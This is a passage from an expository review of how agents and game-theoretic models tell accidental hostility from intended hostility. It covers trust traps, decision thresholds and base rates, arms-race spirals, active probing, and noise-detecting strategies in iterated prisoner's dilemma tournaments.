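The condition is also harder to satisfy than it sounds, because a player's actual strategy depends on its own beliefs about the other. John Nachbar argued in 1997 that good prediction and best response can conflict. Suppose each player's list of hypotheses about the other consists of simple rules, such as "always defect" or "repeat the other's last move". A player with such a list does best by working out which rule the other follows and exploiting it. But that strategy is not a simple rule, so the other player's list does not contain it. Nachbar proved that in many games, making both lists richer in the same way does not remove the conflict. It is therefore easy to leave out the hypothesis that the opponent is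 also learning.

### Mistrust that starts by chance

Mistrust can last even when everyone knows that accidents happen. *War Signals* (Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, 2013) models two ethnic groups, A and B. In each period, A decides whether to attack B. If it does not, members of the two groups meet in pairs to trade, which pays well only if both partners cooperate. B does not know whether A is trustworthy, meaning that many of its members are inclined to cooperate.

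The value of war is random. In the simplest version, with probability λ war is so profitable that even a trustworthy group attacks, and with the same probability it is so costly that even an untrustworthy group keeps the peace. Otherwise, A compares what it would gain from war with what it would gain from trade.

While B trusts A, trade is valuable, and only an untrustworthy A attacks in ordinary times. Each peaceful period therefore multiplies B's odds that A is trustworthy by (1 − λ)/λ, and each war divides them by the same factor, which is nine if λ is 10%. But a run of unlucky wars can push B's trust below a threshold. B's members then cooperate so little that trade is no longer worth protecting, so even a trustworthy A attacks in ordinary times. In the same example, it goes from attacking in 10% of periods to attacking in 90%. Since both kinds of group now behave alike, B learns nothing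 from war or peace, and its trust never recovers.

The probability that a trustworthy A ever falls into this trap is

(λ/(1 − λ))^k

where k is how far wars must outnumber peaceful periods to push B's trust below the threshold. If λ is 10% and k is 2, the probability is 1 in 81. One accidental war raises it to 1 in 9.

B reasons correctly throughout, and its hypothesis set contains the truth. Once in the trap, it is right to expect war, but it cannot discover that A would usually keep the peace if B trusted it more. Peacekeepers have no lasting effect in this model because enforced peace is not evidence of goodwill.

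Rohner and colleagues also studied 174 countries between 1949 and 2008. Countries that had a civil war in one five-year period were 36 percentage points more likely to have one in the next, or 30 points after controlling for income, oil, democracy and other factors. The model predicts this persistence, but so do other theories, such as the theory that wars leave cheap weapons behind. Rohner and colleagues do not claim to have shown that mistrust causes civil wars.

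Players can recover from a conflict if they reason about how it may have begun. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) model two groups that take turns acting. Each player sees only a signal of the last act toward it. As in their model described earlier, a peaceful act looks hostile with probability π, but a hostile act never looks peaceful. Each group believes with prior probability μ₀ that the other is bad, meaning always hostile. A normal player that sees hostility responds with hostility, and the next player does the same, so a single misperception starts a spiral.

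A player that sees hostility in round t knows that there have been t chances for such an accident. The probability that the other group is bad is therefore

μ_t = μ₀ / [μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)^t)]

If μ₀ is 20% and π is 1%, this probability is 96% in round 1, 72% in round 10 and 61% in round 17. With the payoffs of the first-strike game described earlier, a peaceful gesture is worth the risk once the probability falls below 62%. The player in round 17 therefore makes the gesture, whatever it has just seen, and the count of rounds then starts again. If the other group is normal, the gesture usually ends the spiral.

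Making misperceptions rarer helps less than one might expect. The table uses the same payoffs and prior, for the case where both groups are actually normal.

| Chance of misperception | Rounds between fresh starts | Share of rounds in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 14.5% |
| 1% | 17 | 8.5% |
| 0.1% | 163 | 7.8% |

When misperceptions are rare, an apparent attack is strong evidence of a bad group, so the players take longer to forgive it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the losses from conflict do not vanish as the probability of a misperception, π, approaches zero, unless the prior probability of a bad group does too.

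Memory accounts for much of the difference between the two models. In *War Signals*, evidence accumulates until the groups reach lasting peace or the trap. In *Cycles of Conflict*, nobody remembers how the fighting began. A group that knew its own act had started the spiral would see that the other side's hostility was no evidence of bad character, and would make peace at once. A program with complete logs might work this out, but only if it could consider that the other side was retaliating. The observer that considers only "friendly" and "hostile" could not work it out even with complete logs.

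### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

Posterior probabilities only compare the hypotheses on a list with each other. They add up to 100% even when every hypothesis is wrong, so they do not show that the true explanation is missing. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes hypothesis sets that can trap an agent in an endless cycle, in which it believes it is choosing the right actions for its task but the task requires others. In one example, the agent has to choose the same action as another player, and its only hypothesis is that the player alternates between right and left, starting with right. If the player alternates but starts with left, the agent will choose the wrong side every time.

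Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) offer a remedy in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* Their program tests a hypothesis by using it to generate imaginary sequences of actions. It scores the real and imaginary sequences for how well they match the hypothesis, and rejects the hypothesis if the real sequence's score is very unusual compared with the imaginary ones.

In the example of the clumsy agent, even a simple count of defections would show that neither hypothesis on the list fits. The agent defects six times in 20 typical rounds. A hostile agent would defect six times or fewer in 0.65% of such runs, and a friendly agent would defect six times or more in about 0.03%, so both hypotheses fail a test at the 1% level. By then, the observer that started with a 5% probability of hostility has raised it to 46%, so the test can warn the observer before it considers hostility the more likely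 explanation.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test also handles hypotheses whose predictions change from round to round, for which a simple count is not enough. They tried it in 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. When the other agent acted at random, with probabilities that changed over time, the best versions of the test were right nearly 100% of the time.

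The test did worse when the other agent adapted to the observer's play. It usually kept correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones, because the observer never took the actions that would have revealed the difference. A fails to discover B's real rule for the same reason. Accuracy improved when the observer chose its actions at random, but it stayed fairly low against agents controlled by neural networks. Random probing is also risky outside a simulation, since a stranger may mistake the probes for attacks.

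Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that an agent that has rejected its hypotheses build a new one or fall back on a default plan such as maximin, which means choosing the action with the least bad worst outcome. Maximin is risky when the problem is mistaken hostility. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the maximin action is to defect, because the worst result is then 1 instead of 0. In the first-strike game it is to strike, because −2 is better than −5, so an agent that recognized it did not understand its neighbor would attack it. Asking for an explanation, or waiting if the stakes allow, would often be a better default. Building a new hypothesis is harder to automate, and Albrecht and Stone list getting agents to revise their own models among the field's open problems.

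### Agents without a fixed list

It is uncertain how far these results apply to real systems. Berk's theorem describes beliefs as the number of observations grows without limit, but many encounters end after a few moves. For players who treat the world as unchanging and care only about the current round, Esponda and Pouzo show where behavior ends up if it settles. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) points out that behavior sometimes never settles.

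Language-model agents differ more fundamentally, because they have no explicit list of hypotheses and can think of new ones partway through a task. In *Trilemma* (2026), each agent represents an employee, and some employees have secrets. In 62 runs, the agent for one data scientist, who was secretly reluctant to work with a colleague, wondered whether the other data scientist was reluctant too. "Maybe Alice also doesn't want to work with Bob!" one agent wrote. Such an idea could change what an agent did next.

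This ability might help an agent whose list of hypotheses omits the true explanation, but the theorems give little indication of how well it would work. An ideal Bayesian assigns all its prior probabilities before the first observation, so the theory does not specify how much weight to give an explanation that occurs to the agent in round 30. The benefit also depends on which explanations the agent thinks of, and when. The agents in *Trilemma* usually started from their own employee's secret, and an agent that thinks of "accident" only after it has retaliated gains little from the idea.

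## How sure an agent must be before it acts against another

Whether an agent should act on a suspicion depends on how likely the other agent is to be hostile and on how bad it would be to act against a harmless agent or hold back against a hostile one. The decision threshold is the probability of hostility above which an agent does better by acting against the other agent than by holding back.

### Deriving the threshold

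Take the first-strike game described earlier, and let p be the probability A gives to an attack by B. A's average payoffs are

strike: 1·(1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p

wait: 3·(1 − p) − 5p = 3 − 8p

so striking pays when p is above 2/5. Only two differences matter here. A false alarm costs A 2 points, because striking a neighbor who would have waited earns 1 instead of 3. A miss costs 3 points, because waiting for an attacker earns −5 instead of −2. In general,

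threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which gives 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. Suppose A's payoff when struck while waiting falls from −5 to −20. A miss then costs 18, and the threshold drops to 2/(2 + 18) = 0.1. If A puts the chance of attack at 25%, it should have waited before and should strike now, although it has learned nothing new about B.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the rule for programs that sort cases into two classes. In one example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. If it approves the payment, it earns 2% of an honest one or loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Under the rule, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $5,000 payment if the chance is above about 2%, so it will refuse some large payments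 that are very probably honest.

Elkan also warns against measuring losses from different baselines, an easy mistake when thinking about an attack. An agent struck while waiting falls from 3 to −5. If it attributes all 8 lost points to waiting, its threshold drops to 20%. But it would have lost 5 of those points anyway, since striking an attacker still leaves it with −2.

The formula includes only A's own losses. If A strikes a harmless B that is waiting, B loses 8 points. If A gave B's losses the same weight as its own, the total loss from a false alarm would be 10 points and the threshold would be 10/13, or 77%. By contrast, an agent that ignores probabilities and prepares for the worst opponent behaves in this game as if its threshold were zero.

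### When attackers are rare

As with the raiders and couriers, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of hostile agents and 95% of harmless ones will flag mostly harmless agents if only 10 in 1,000 are hostile. Per 1,000 agents, it flags an average of 9.5 hostile ones and 49.5 harmless ones. A flagged agent therefore has about a 16% chance of being hostile, which is below the 40% threshold but above the 10% one.

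An agent that strikes all 59 flagged agents loses 99 points to false alarms. It saves 28.5 points with the original payoffs and 171 with the harsher ones. With the harsher payoffs, striking is therefore the better policy for that agent, even though five of every six agents it strikes have done nothing wrong.

Learning programs can pick up the wrong base rate from their training data. If this detector had learned from equal numbers of hostile and harmless agents, it would report a 95% chance of hostility for every agent it flagged. Elkan gives a formula for correcting this figure, which lowers it to 16% when 1% of agents are hostile. The correction assumes that hostile and harmless agents each behave as they did in the training data.

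The problem is worse in computer security, where attacks are far rarer. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson expects the person on duty to start ignoring alarms long before the share of real ones falls that low, so false alarms can lead to missed intrusions. Axelsson extrapolates this from studies of industrial plants, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes policies between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all, in which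 the response depends on waiting times.

### Cautious behavior and distorted belief

Biologists have used the same arithmetic to explain why animals are so easily alarmed. Nesse's *The smoke detector principle* (2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise a lion might have made. Fleeing uses 100 calories and gives complete protection, while staying loses the animal 10,000 if the lion is real. The animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. (The general formula also gives 1%, because fleeing from a real lion still uses 100 calories, so a miss loses only the other 9,900.) When a noise only just passes this threshold, fleeing is correct even though 99 flights in 100 are false alarms.

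Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, apply the idea to how people judge one another's intentions. They propose that where one kind of mistake was regularly more harmful than the other, people evolved a bias toward making the less harmful one. Other psychologists have used similar reasoning to explain why people readily suspect an agent behind an unexplained noise.

Haselton and Buss tested the theory on courtship. Among 217 students, women rated men's inclination to avoid commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while men rated it at 3.96. The difference appeared again in a second study of 289 people. According to the theory, trusting an insincere man used to harm a woman more than doubting a sincere one. But the studies compare women's ratings with men's because nobody can measure intentions directly, so they are better evidence that men and women disagree than that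 women are wrong.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that when one error is worse than the other, this justifies biased behavior but not, by itself, biased belief. If a miss is z times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/(1 + z), which falls fast at first, from 50% when the errors are equally bad to 20% when z is 4 and 10% when z is 9. An agent with accurate beliefs can therefore behave in ways that look absurd. In their example, a film star will approach a woman if he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that she is interested. If 2% of women are interested and he knows it, he approaches every woman he meets, and 98% turn him down.

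Frequent false alarms are weak evidence that an agent has a distorted view of others. The agent may overestimate the danger, or it may estimate the danger correctly and have a lot to lose. McKay and Efferson accept that a distorted belief can be useful if a mind cannot form accurate ones, for instance because the necessary brain circuits would require too many resources. In that case, it is better to lean toward the less harmful mistake.

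A program's designer can usually keep belief and threshold separate, but does not always do so. Designers often make a classifier more cautious by changing its training data. To lower its effective threshold from 50% to 10%, the designer keeps only one in nine of the harmless examples. The program then reports a 50% chance of hostility for an agent whose real chance is 10%. Elkan recommends training on the unaltered data and applying the threshold afterwards, because rebalancing has little effect on some standard learning methods.

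A further reason to keep caution out of an estimate of hostility is that other parts of the system may use the same estimate to decide whether to trade with the other agent or warn others about it. If one of them applies a 10% threshold to the inflated estimate, it counts the caution twice and acts against agents whose real chance of being hostile is just over 1%.

### After the first strike

So far, this section has assumed that the two agents will not interact again after each decision. If they will meet again, an agent that was mistaken for an enemy and attacked has good reason to become hostile.

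Suppose A and B will play ten more rounds. If A strikes a harmless B by mistake, both strike in all ten, and A gets −2 in each instead of 3. A now loses 2 + 50 = 52 points from a false alarm. It still loses 3 from a miss, because a hostile B would have kept striking whatever A did. The threshold rises from 40% to 52/55, or about 95%. Even with the harsher payoff of −20, it rises from 10% to 74%.

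This depends on both sides surviving the first strike. If A's strike would disable B for good, B couldn't retaliate, and the ten rounds of losses would come instead from failing to strike a hostile B.

### Fear of the other side's fear

The probability p also depends on what B expects of A, as it did for the householder and the burglar. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, works out whether two sides' small suspicions can increase each other until both sides attack.

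In Schelling's main example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a lone attack 0.5, being attacked −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0, so each side does better by attacking if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. Each side also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, and both know these chances. If both chances are 20%, neither side has reason to strike and each knows this about the other, so they keep the peace. If B's chance is 80%, A attacks in self-defense, and B, foreseeing this, attacks too. Suspicion doesn't build up gradually, because the fear of being feared adds nothing unless the chance of an irrational or accidental attack is already high enough to make one side strike.

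Fear builds up between two sides if it directly changes the chance of an attack. A nervous householder is more likely to shoot, which makes the burglar nervous, which frightens the householder further. Schelling shows that a calm government with an imperfect warning system can get into the same cycle. When an attack seems likelier, the government sets its system to react to weaker signals, which makes the system more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. The rival then faces a greater danger of accidental attack and adjusts its own system. Both can end up worse off than if they had agreed on less sensitive settings. A rich country may even gain by paying to improve its rival's warning system.

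Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, describe a spiral that requires neither nerves nor faulty equipment. Two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building costs c, an amount that varies between governments and that each keeps secret. A government gains μ if it arms alone and loses d if it stays unarmed while the other arms. The threshold formula then says to build if the chance that the other government builds is above

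(c − μ)/(d − μ)

A government whose cost is below μ always builds. One whose cost is slightly above μ has a threshold near zero, so it builds too, because the other government might be one that always does. This raises the probability that any given government builds. The higher probability exceeds the threshold of governments with somewhat higher costs, so they build too, and so on.

For example, let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with μ = 1 and d = 125. Only 1% of possible governments always build. That risk is enough to make 2.2% build, which is enough to make 3.8% build, then 5.7%, and by the fourteenth step everyone builds. All of this happens in the governments' reasoning, before anyone has built anything. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is the only equilibrium, however few governments always build, if

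F(c)·d ≥ c for every possible cost c

where F(c) is the share of governments with costs of c or less.

The condition requires enough governments with low thresholds for fear to spread from each step to the next. If all governments outside the 1% had a cost of at least 20, their thresholds would be at least 15%, and they could all stay unarmed. Similarly, in the first-strike game, everyone but a few attackers could hold back if their threshold were 40%. The result also assumes that governments follow the reasoning to the end, and one that stopped after three or four steps might well decide not to build.

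Talk can stop this spiral even though either side is free to lie. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, governments with the highest costs truthfully claim to be doves, and those with the lowest costs falsely claim the same. The ones in between say they are hawks, because they most want to know what the other side will do. Neither side arms if both claim to be hawks, but both arm if only one does. When both claim to be doves, each knows that the other is not one of the governments in between, which keeps the fear from spreading. If governments that always build are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. However, in other equilibria both sides ignore the messages. Talk also would not fix an unreliable warning system.

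### Checking first

The threshold formula also applies only if A must decide now. Suppose A puts the chance of attack at 45%, slightly above its 40% threshold. A's average payoff is −0.35 if it strikes at once and −0.6 if it waits. If A can first run a check that is right 90% of the time and acts on the result, it averages about 0.5. The check is worth running unless a hostile B has more than a 70% chance of striking before A finishes it.

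If the payoff for being struck while waiting is −20, that limit falls to about 2.5%. Jervis, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote, explains the outbreak of war in 1914 similarly. Each continental power believed that striking first would give it a major advantage, so waiting to learn the other side's intentions could mean defeat.

An agent can also act to make the other reveal its intentions. Shen and How (2019), in *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to do this at a simulated checkpoint. A stranger who is either neutral or hostile approaches. In each of ten rounds, the program picks one of three signals, and the stranger either stops or keeps coming.

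| Signal | Chance that a neutral stranger keeps coming | Penalty for using it on a neutral stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Hand signal | 40% | 0.1 |
| Loudspeaker | 25% | 0.3 |
| Flare | 10% | 0.7 |

Harsher signals can reveal more about whether a stranger is hostile. If an attacker kept coming 80% of the time whatever the signal, a stranger who walked past a hand signal would be at twice the odds of being hostile, and one who walked past a flare would be at eight times the odds. The program therefore has to weigh what a signal would reveal against the harm it could do to someone who may be innocent. Its reward rises as it becomes more certain that the stranger is hostile or that the stranger is neutral, whether or not it is right, so it depends on a good model of how both kinds of stranger react.

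Shen and How compared the learned program with a conventional planner that used the hand signal when its suspicion was low, the loudspeaker when it was higher, and never the flare. A deceptive attacker could manipulate the planner by stopping whenever the planner's suspicion rose too far. The learned program chose its signals partly at random and was much better at recognizing this attacker. Its advantage was small against attackers that had learned to exploit whichever system they faced. Shen and How report results only for hostile strangers, so the tests do not show how often the program would suspect a neutral stranger who had misunderstood the signals.

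Later work has applied the idea to driving. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car chooses maneuvers partly to reduce its uncertainty about what another driver intends.

An agent can also probe another by cooperating with it. Mahadew and Shock had their agent play against a partner that repeats the other player's last move, with 10% execution noise. Between about rounds 15 and 25, the agent expected to learn far more about its partner from cooperating than from defecting, and its probability of cooperating rose to about 90%. After that, it had little left to learn and kept cooperating for the payoff. In that game, an agent loses one point by cooperating with a player who defects. Cooperating gives a harmless partner no reason to retaliate, whereas a flare might.

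Agents may not probe when they most need to. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), which concerns agents' beliefs about their environment rather than about each other, proves that an agent that probes only where it is uncertain cannot correct its confident false beliefs. The observer that was 98% sure a clumsy agent was hostile would have seen no reason to check. Requiring a quick check before any irreversible act, however sure the agent is, would at least give it a chance to discover its mistake.

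## Programs that separate accidents from intentions in repeated games

When two players meet many times, an agent can often tell whether a defection was an accident by waiting to see what happens next. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for repeated play, cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move, so it retaliates without waiting. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and A slips once, B defects in the next round and A defects in the round after. They take turns defecting until another slip changes the pattern, sometimes to constant mutual defection. Over a long enough game, even rare slips leave the pair in each of the four possible outcomes a quarter of the time, as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player then averages 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 that steady cooperation would earn.

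Older remedies forgive by a fixed rule. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a player can exploit it by defecting every other round. Generous tit-for-tat ignores a random share of defections, say 10%. Neither rule takes account of what caused a defection, so a partner with a long record of cooperation is forgiven no more readily than a stranger.

### Waiting to see whether a change lasts

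A story from the First World War inspired a program that does use the partner's record. British and German infantry were keeping an informal peace when a salvo landed near the trenches. The British swore at the Germans until a German soldier climbed onto his parapet, apologized and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, argue that the apology was convincing because it fitted the German infantry's earlier behavior.

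Au and Nau's program, the Derived Belief Strategy, predicts the other player's next move using a rule for each of the four possible outcomes of a round. It starts by assuming that the other player uses tit-for-tat, then updates the rules during play. If the other player responds to an outcome in the same way several times in a row (three in their illustration), the program adopts a deterministic rule, such as "after mutual cooperation, this player cooperates". Otherwise, it estimates how likely each response is, giving recent rounds more weight.

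When the other player breaks a learned rule, the program keeps using the rule and starts counting violations. A single move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. If the count passes a limit (four in the most successful version), the program treats the other player's behavior as changed and starts learning new rules. It still chooses moves using the old rules until new evidence contradicts them, because a sudden change in its own play could upset the partner. It picks the move with the best expected score over the next 60 rounds, assuming the current rules will hold.

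This limit is generous. At 10% noise, the chance that five given moves are all slips is 1 in 100,000, while a player that has really reversed its rule has a 59% chance of breaking the old one five times in a row. Five breaks therefore favor a real change by about 59,000 to 1. With a much lower limit, the program would often mistake slips for a real change in a long game. Au and Nau calculate that two slips in a row occur somewhere in 84% of 200-round games, and three in a row in 16%.

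A program loses few points by being patient compared with ending a good partnership by mistake. Cooperating with a player that has turned hostile loses one point a round, so five rounds of patience lose about five points. Ending a good partnership loses two points a round for as long as the mutual defection lasts. Patience also helps when the program's own move goes wrong. Players aren't told about errors in their own moves, so the partner's retaliation looks unprovoked to the program. The program treats this retaliation as noise too, and cooperation resumes if the partner soon stops retaliating.

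### The 2005 tournament

Au and Nau entered nine versions of the program in the noisy category of the 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Competition, which had 165 entrants, 10% noise and games of 200 rounds. All nine finished in the top 25, and seven in the top ten. The best came third, with an average of 408 points a game.

The two programs ahead of the Derived Belief Strategy, with 434 and 414 points, each had 19 accomplices submitted by the same entrant. The accomplices recognized their leader by an agreed series of opening moves. They then cooperated while it defected, and defected against almost every other program. In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, Au (2006) recalculated the scores after removing accomplices at random from each team. The Derived Belief Strategy overtook one rival once three accomplices per team were gone, and the other once nine were gone.

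The next table shows how often each outcome occurred when three of the programs played the 105 entrants that did not belong to such teams.

| Program | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only the program defects | Both defect | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived Belief Strategy (best version) | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 33 |

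The Derived Belief Strategy achieved as much mutual cooperation as tit-for-two-tats, but other players exploited it less often.

Au and Nau also entered a program that learned its partner's behavior from weighted frequencies without trying to detect noise. It finished around 30th in three runs of the tournament and around 70th in the other two. This suggests that noise detection made much of the difference, although the two programs also forgave differently. Noise detection was helped by the fact that many tournament programs follow simple, fixed rules, which make an accident easier to spot than it would be in a player that acts at random.

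### A test in the game of Chicken

In *Symbolic Noise Detection in the Noisy Iterated Chicken Game*, Au, Kraus and Nau tried the idea in other games. They built a filter that fits around any program and corrects its record of the other player's moves. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, each gets 4 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, both get nothing. Swerving counts as cooperating. The researchers ran programs written by 37 students, both with and without the filter, in 300-round games with 10% noise. To keep the filter simple, they had it immediately treat every break of a rule as noise, so the test provides little evidence about the value of waiting.

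The filter predicted the other player's moves with 96% accuracy, but only 71% of its corrections were right. In an average game, it corrected 18 accidents and wrongly changed 7 intended moves. The gap is again due to the base rate, since nine moves in ten are intended.

The average score rose by only about 10 points out of a possible 1,500. In a second game, where two players want to meet but prefer different places, the players changed their behavior more often, only 59% of the corrections were right, and some of the stronger programs scored lower with the filter. Removing noise did not make play more cooperative. In Chicken, the share of rounds in which the filter's user drove on and the other player swerved rose from 30% to 36%, mostly replacing rounds in which both swerved.

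### Intention as a hidden cause

The Derived Belief Strategy infers an accident when the other player's move doesn't match that player's rule, so it works best with partners whose rules are rigid. It keeps no separate record of what the other player intended, whereas Mahadew and Shock make the intention part of the agent's model.

A standard learning program tracks only executed moves, so it cannot represent that B meant to cooperate. It makes the same prediction after a defection whether B defected by accident or on purpose. It may learn that cooperation follows, say, 60% of B's defections, but this figure is an average over accidental and intentional defections.

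Mahadew and Shock's model defines the situation as the pair of moves the players intended, and treats the moves they executed only as evidence of those intentions. At 10% noise, both players execute their intended moves 81% of the time, each player slips alone 9% of the time, and both slip 1% of the time. After each round, the agent infers what its opponent intended by combining what it expected the opponent to intend with what the opponent did. It also keeps a tally of how the opponent's intentions depend on the previous round, and uses this tally to set its prior for the next round.

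How much the agent should forgive then follows from the evidence. Take an agent that considers h rounds together, and compare two explanations of what it has seen. In the first, B meant to cooperate in all h rounds, so every defection was a slip. In the second, B meant to defect in all of them, so every cooperative move was a slip. If p is the prior probability that B means to cooperate in a single round, the first explanation has a prior of p^h, and the second gets the rest. The largest number of defections that the agent still attributes to noise is

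k* = ⌊½(h + ln[p^h/(1 − p^h)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε])⌋

where ε is the noise rate and the outer brackets mean rounding down. With three rounds, a 95% prior and 10% noise, the formula gives 1.9, so the agent forgives one defection. The prior odds that B was friendly throughout are 0.857 to 0.143, or about 6 to 1. Each cooperative move multiplies these odds by nine, and each defection divides them by nine. One defection among the three moves leaves odds of 54 to 1 in B's favor, while two defections leave odds of 2 to 3.

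The odds of 54 to 1 are too high, because a partner that did not mean to cooperate in every round may have meant to defect in only one. If B's intention can vary independently from round to round, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. The agent still forgives one defection but not two. In the five-round cases that Mahadew and Shock check, allowing for mixed intentions lowers the number of defections the agent forgives by at most one.

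### What inferring intentions gains

Mahadew and Shock compared this agent with one that learned and planned the same way but represented only executed moves. They ran games of 5,000 rounds with 30 random seeds, at six noise levels from 0% to 25%.

They report that the agent that inferred intentions had an advantage against tit-for-tat at all noise levels, although the two agents had nearly converged at 25% noise. The advantage looks small in the shorter games used to tune the agents. In those games, at 10% noise, the chosen version of each agent averaged 2.57 points a round, and mutual cooperation occurred in 63% of rounds for the agent that inferred intentions and 57% for the other.

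Representing intentions was not enough to sustain high cooperation. When Mahadew and Shock removed the part of the score that rewards an agent for gaining information, neither agent exceeded 20% mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat under noise. The full agent had reached 70% at 10% noise. Au and Nau had deliberately left exploration out of their program because a test defection could permanently provoke some opponents. Mahadew and Shock's agent largely avoided this danger because it learned more about tit-for-tat by cooperating.

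The agent that inferred intentions scored slightly less than the other agent against win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1. Under noise, both agents learned to exploit this strategy by defecting. A win-stay, lose-shift player that meets constant defection alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the exploiter alternates between earning 5 points and 1, which averages 3, as much as mutual cooperation. The agent that inferred intentions took longer to start exploiting because it was more inclined to trust.

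The comparison has a weakness, because only the agent that inferred intentions knew the true noise rate. Mahadew and Shock argue that the other agent could not have used the rate, since it did not infer intentions. But they mention that giving that agent a prior that reflects the noise recovers much of the advantage, though it biases the agent's learning.

The advantage also largely disappeared in a stag hunt, where players have no greedy motive to defect and it matters less whether a past defection was exploitation or error.

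### How two good observers stop cooperating

When both players inferred intentions, cooperation was almost perfect without noise but fell to about 25% at noise levels between 10% and 15%. The agents then scored worse than those that saw only executed moves.

| Noise | Prior needed to forgive a single defection | Average prior learned by round 500 | Chance that good intent lasts five rounds | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
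|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95.4% | 79% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 90.7% | 61% | 60% |
| 15% | 85% | 76.1% | 26% | 25% |

The second column is the 1 − ε line from the first section, and the fourth is the learned prior raised to the fifth power, because these agents planned five rounds ahead. At 5% and 10% noise, the learned prior is just high enough for the agents to forgive one defection, but at 15% it is well below the 1 − ε line.

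A cluster of slips can push A's belief in B's good intent below 50%, even though neither player's intentions have changed. A then defects on purpose, and B correctly identifies this as hostile and retaliates. Both agents count these deliberate defections, which lowers the prior probability of good intent that each will apply to the next slip. They then forgive less often, which makes another breakdown more likely.

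The agents could still recognize noise. Even at 15% noise, a partner that meant to cooperate for five rounds would defect few enough times to be forgiven in 97% of cases, but such partners had become rare. This collapse did not happen against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat follows the same rule however often the agent wrongly retaliates.

The close match between the last two columns is based on only three noise levels, as Mahadew and Shock acknowledge. The learned prior is also partly a result of the collapse, because the average at 15% noise probably includes pairs that had already stopped cooperating by round 500.

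Agents' starting assumptions strongly affected cooperation near the threshold. At 15% noise, agents that initially expected reciprocity cooperated with each other in 71% of rounds, compared with 26% for agents with no initial expectation and 14% for agents that expected defection. The Derived Belief Strategy also starts by expecting reciprocity.

Slower learning also helped. In the tuning games at 10% noise, agents that planned five rounds ahead cooperated in 74% of rounds when they updated their model of the other player every 50 rounds, but in only 17% when they updated it every five rounds. Frequent updates let a brief run of slips change the model before later evidence could correct it.

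### Reasoning about what the partner believes

Mahadew and Shock's agent can learn that B tends to defect after A does, but it has no model of what B believes about A. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, add one. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, tries to work out what kind of player it faces and cares about players that it thinks are like itself. With a single partner, it maximizes

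own payoff + b × partner's payoff

where b is its current probability that the partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. This probability starts at 50%, and the other possible types share the rest equally.

Suppose a player can either keep 1 point or give it up so that its partner gets 3. The Reciprocator gives if 3b is greater than 1, where b is the probability it assigns to its partner also being a Reciprocator. It therefore gives only when b is above one-third. Suppose also that one move in ten is accidentally reversed, and that the only other types are selfish players and unconditional altruists. If the partner keeps its point on the first move, b drops to 17% and the Reciprocator stops giving. If the partner gives once and then keeps, b is 50%, and if it gives five times first, b is 67%. The Reciprocator therefore forgives a later lapse more readily than an early one.

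These figures assume that the partner had good reason to give. If Bob has just refused to help Alice, her refusal to help him may be fair retaliation, so Bob must consider what Alice believes about him, which starts the endless regress mentioned in the first section. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues stop this regress by assuming that players who saw the same events know that they did. Each agent can then keep one set of beliefs for everything it and its partner have both seen, instead of a growing stack of beliefs about beliefs. This lets the agent explain a refusal as retaliation, which an observer limited to "friendly" and "hostile" cannot do.

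The researchers put these agents into simulated populations in which successful types spread by imitation. The games varied in payoffs and number of options. When the Reciprocator's only rivals were selfish players and altruists, it became the most common type once each pair played at least three rounds. With nine rounds, it beat selfish players at error rates below 30%.

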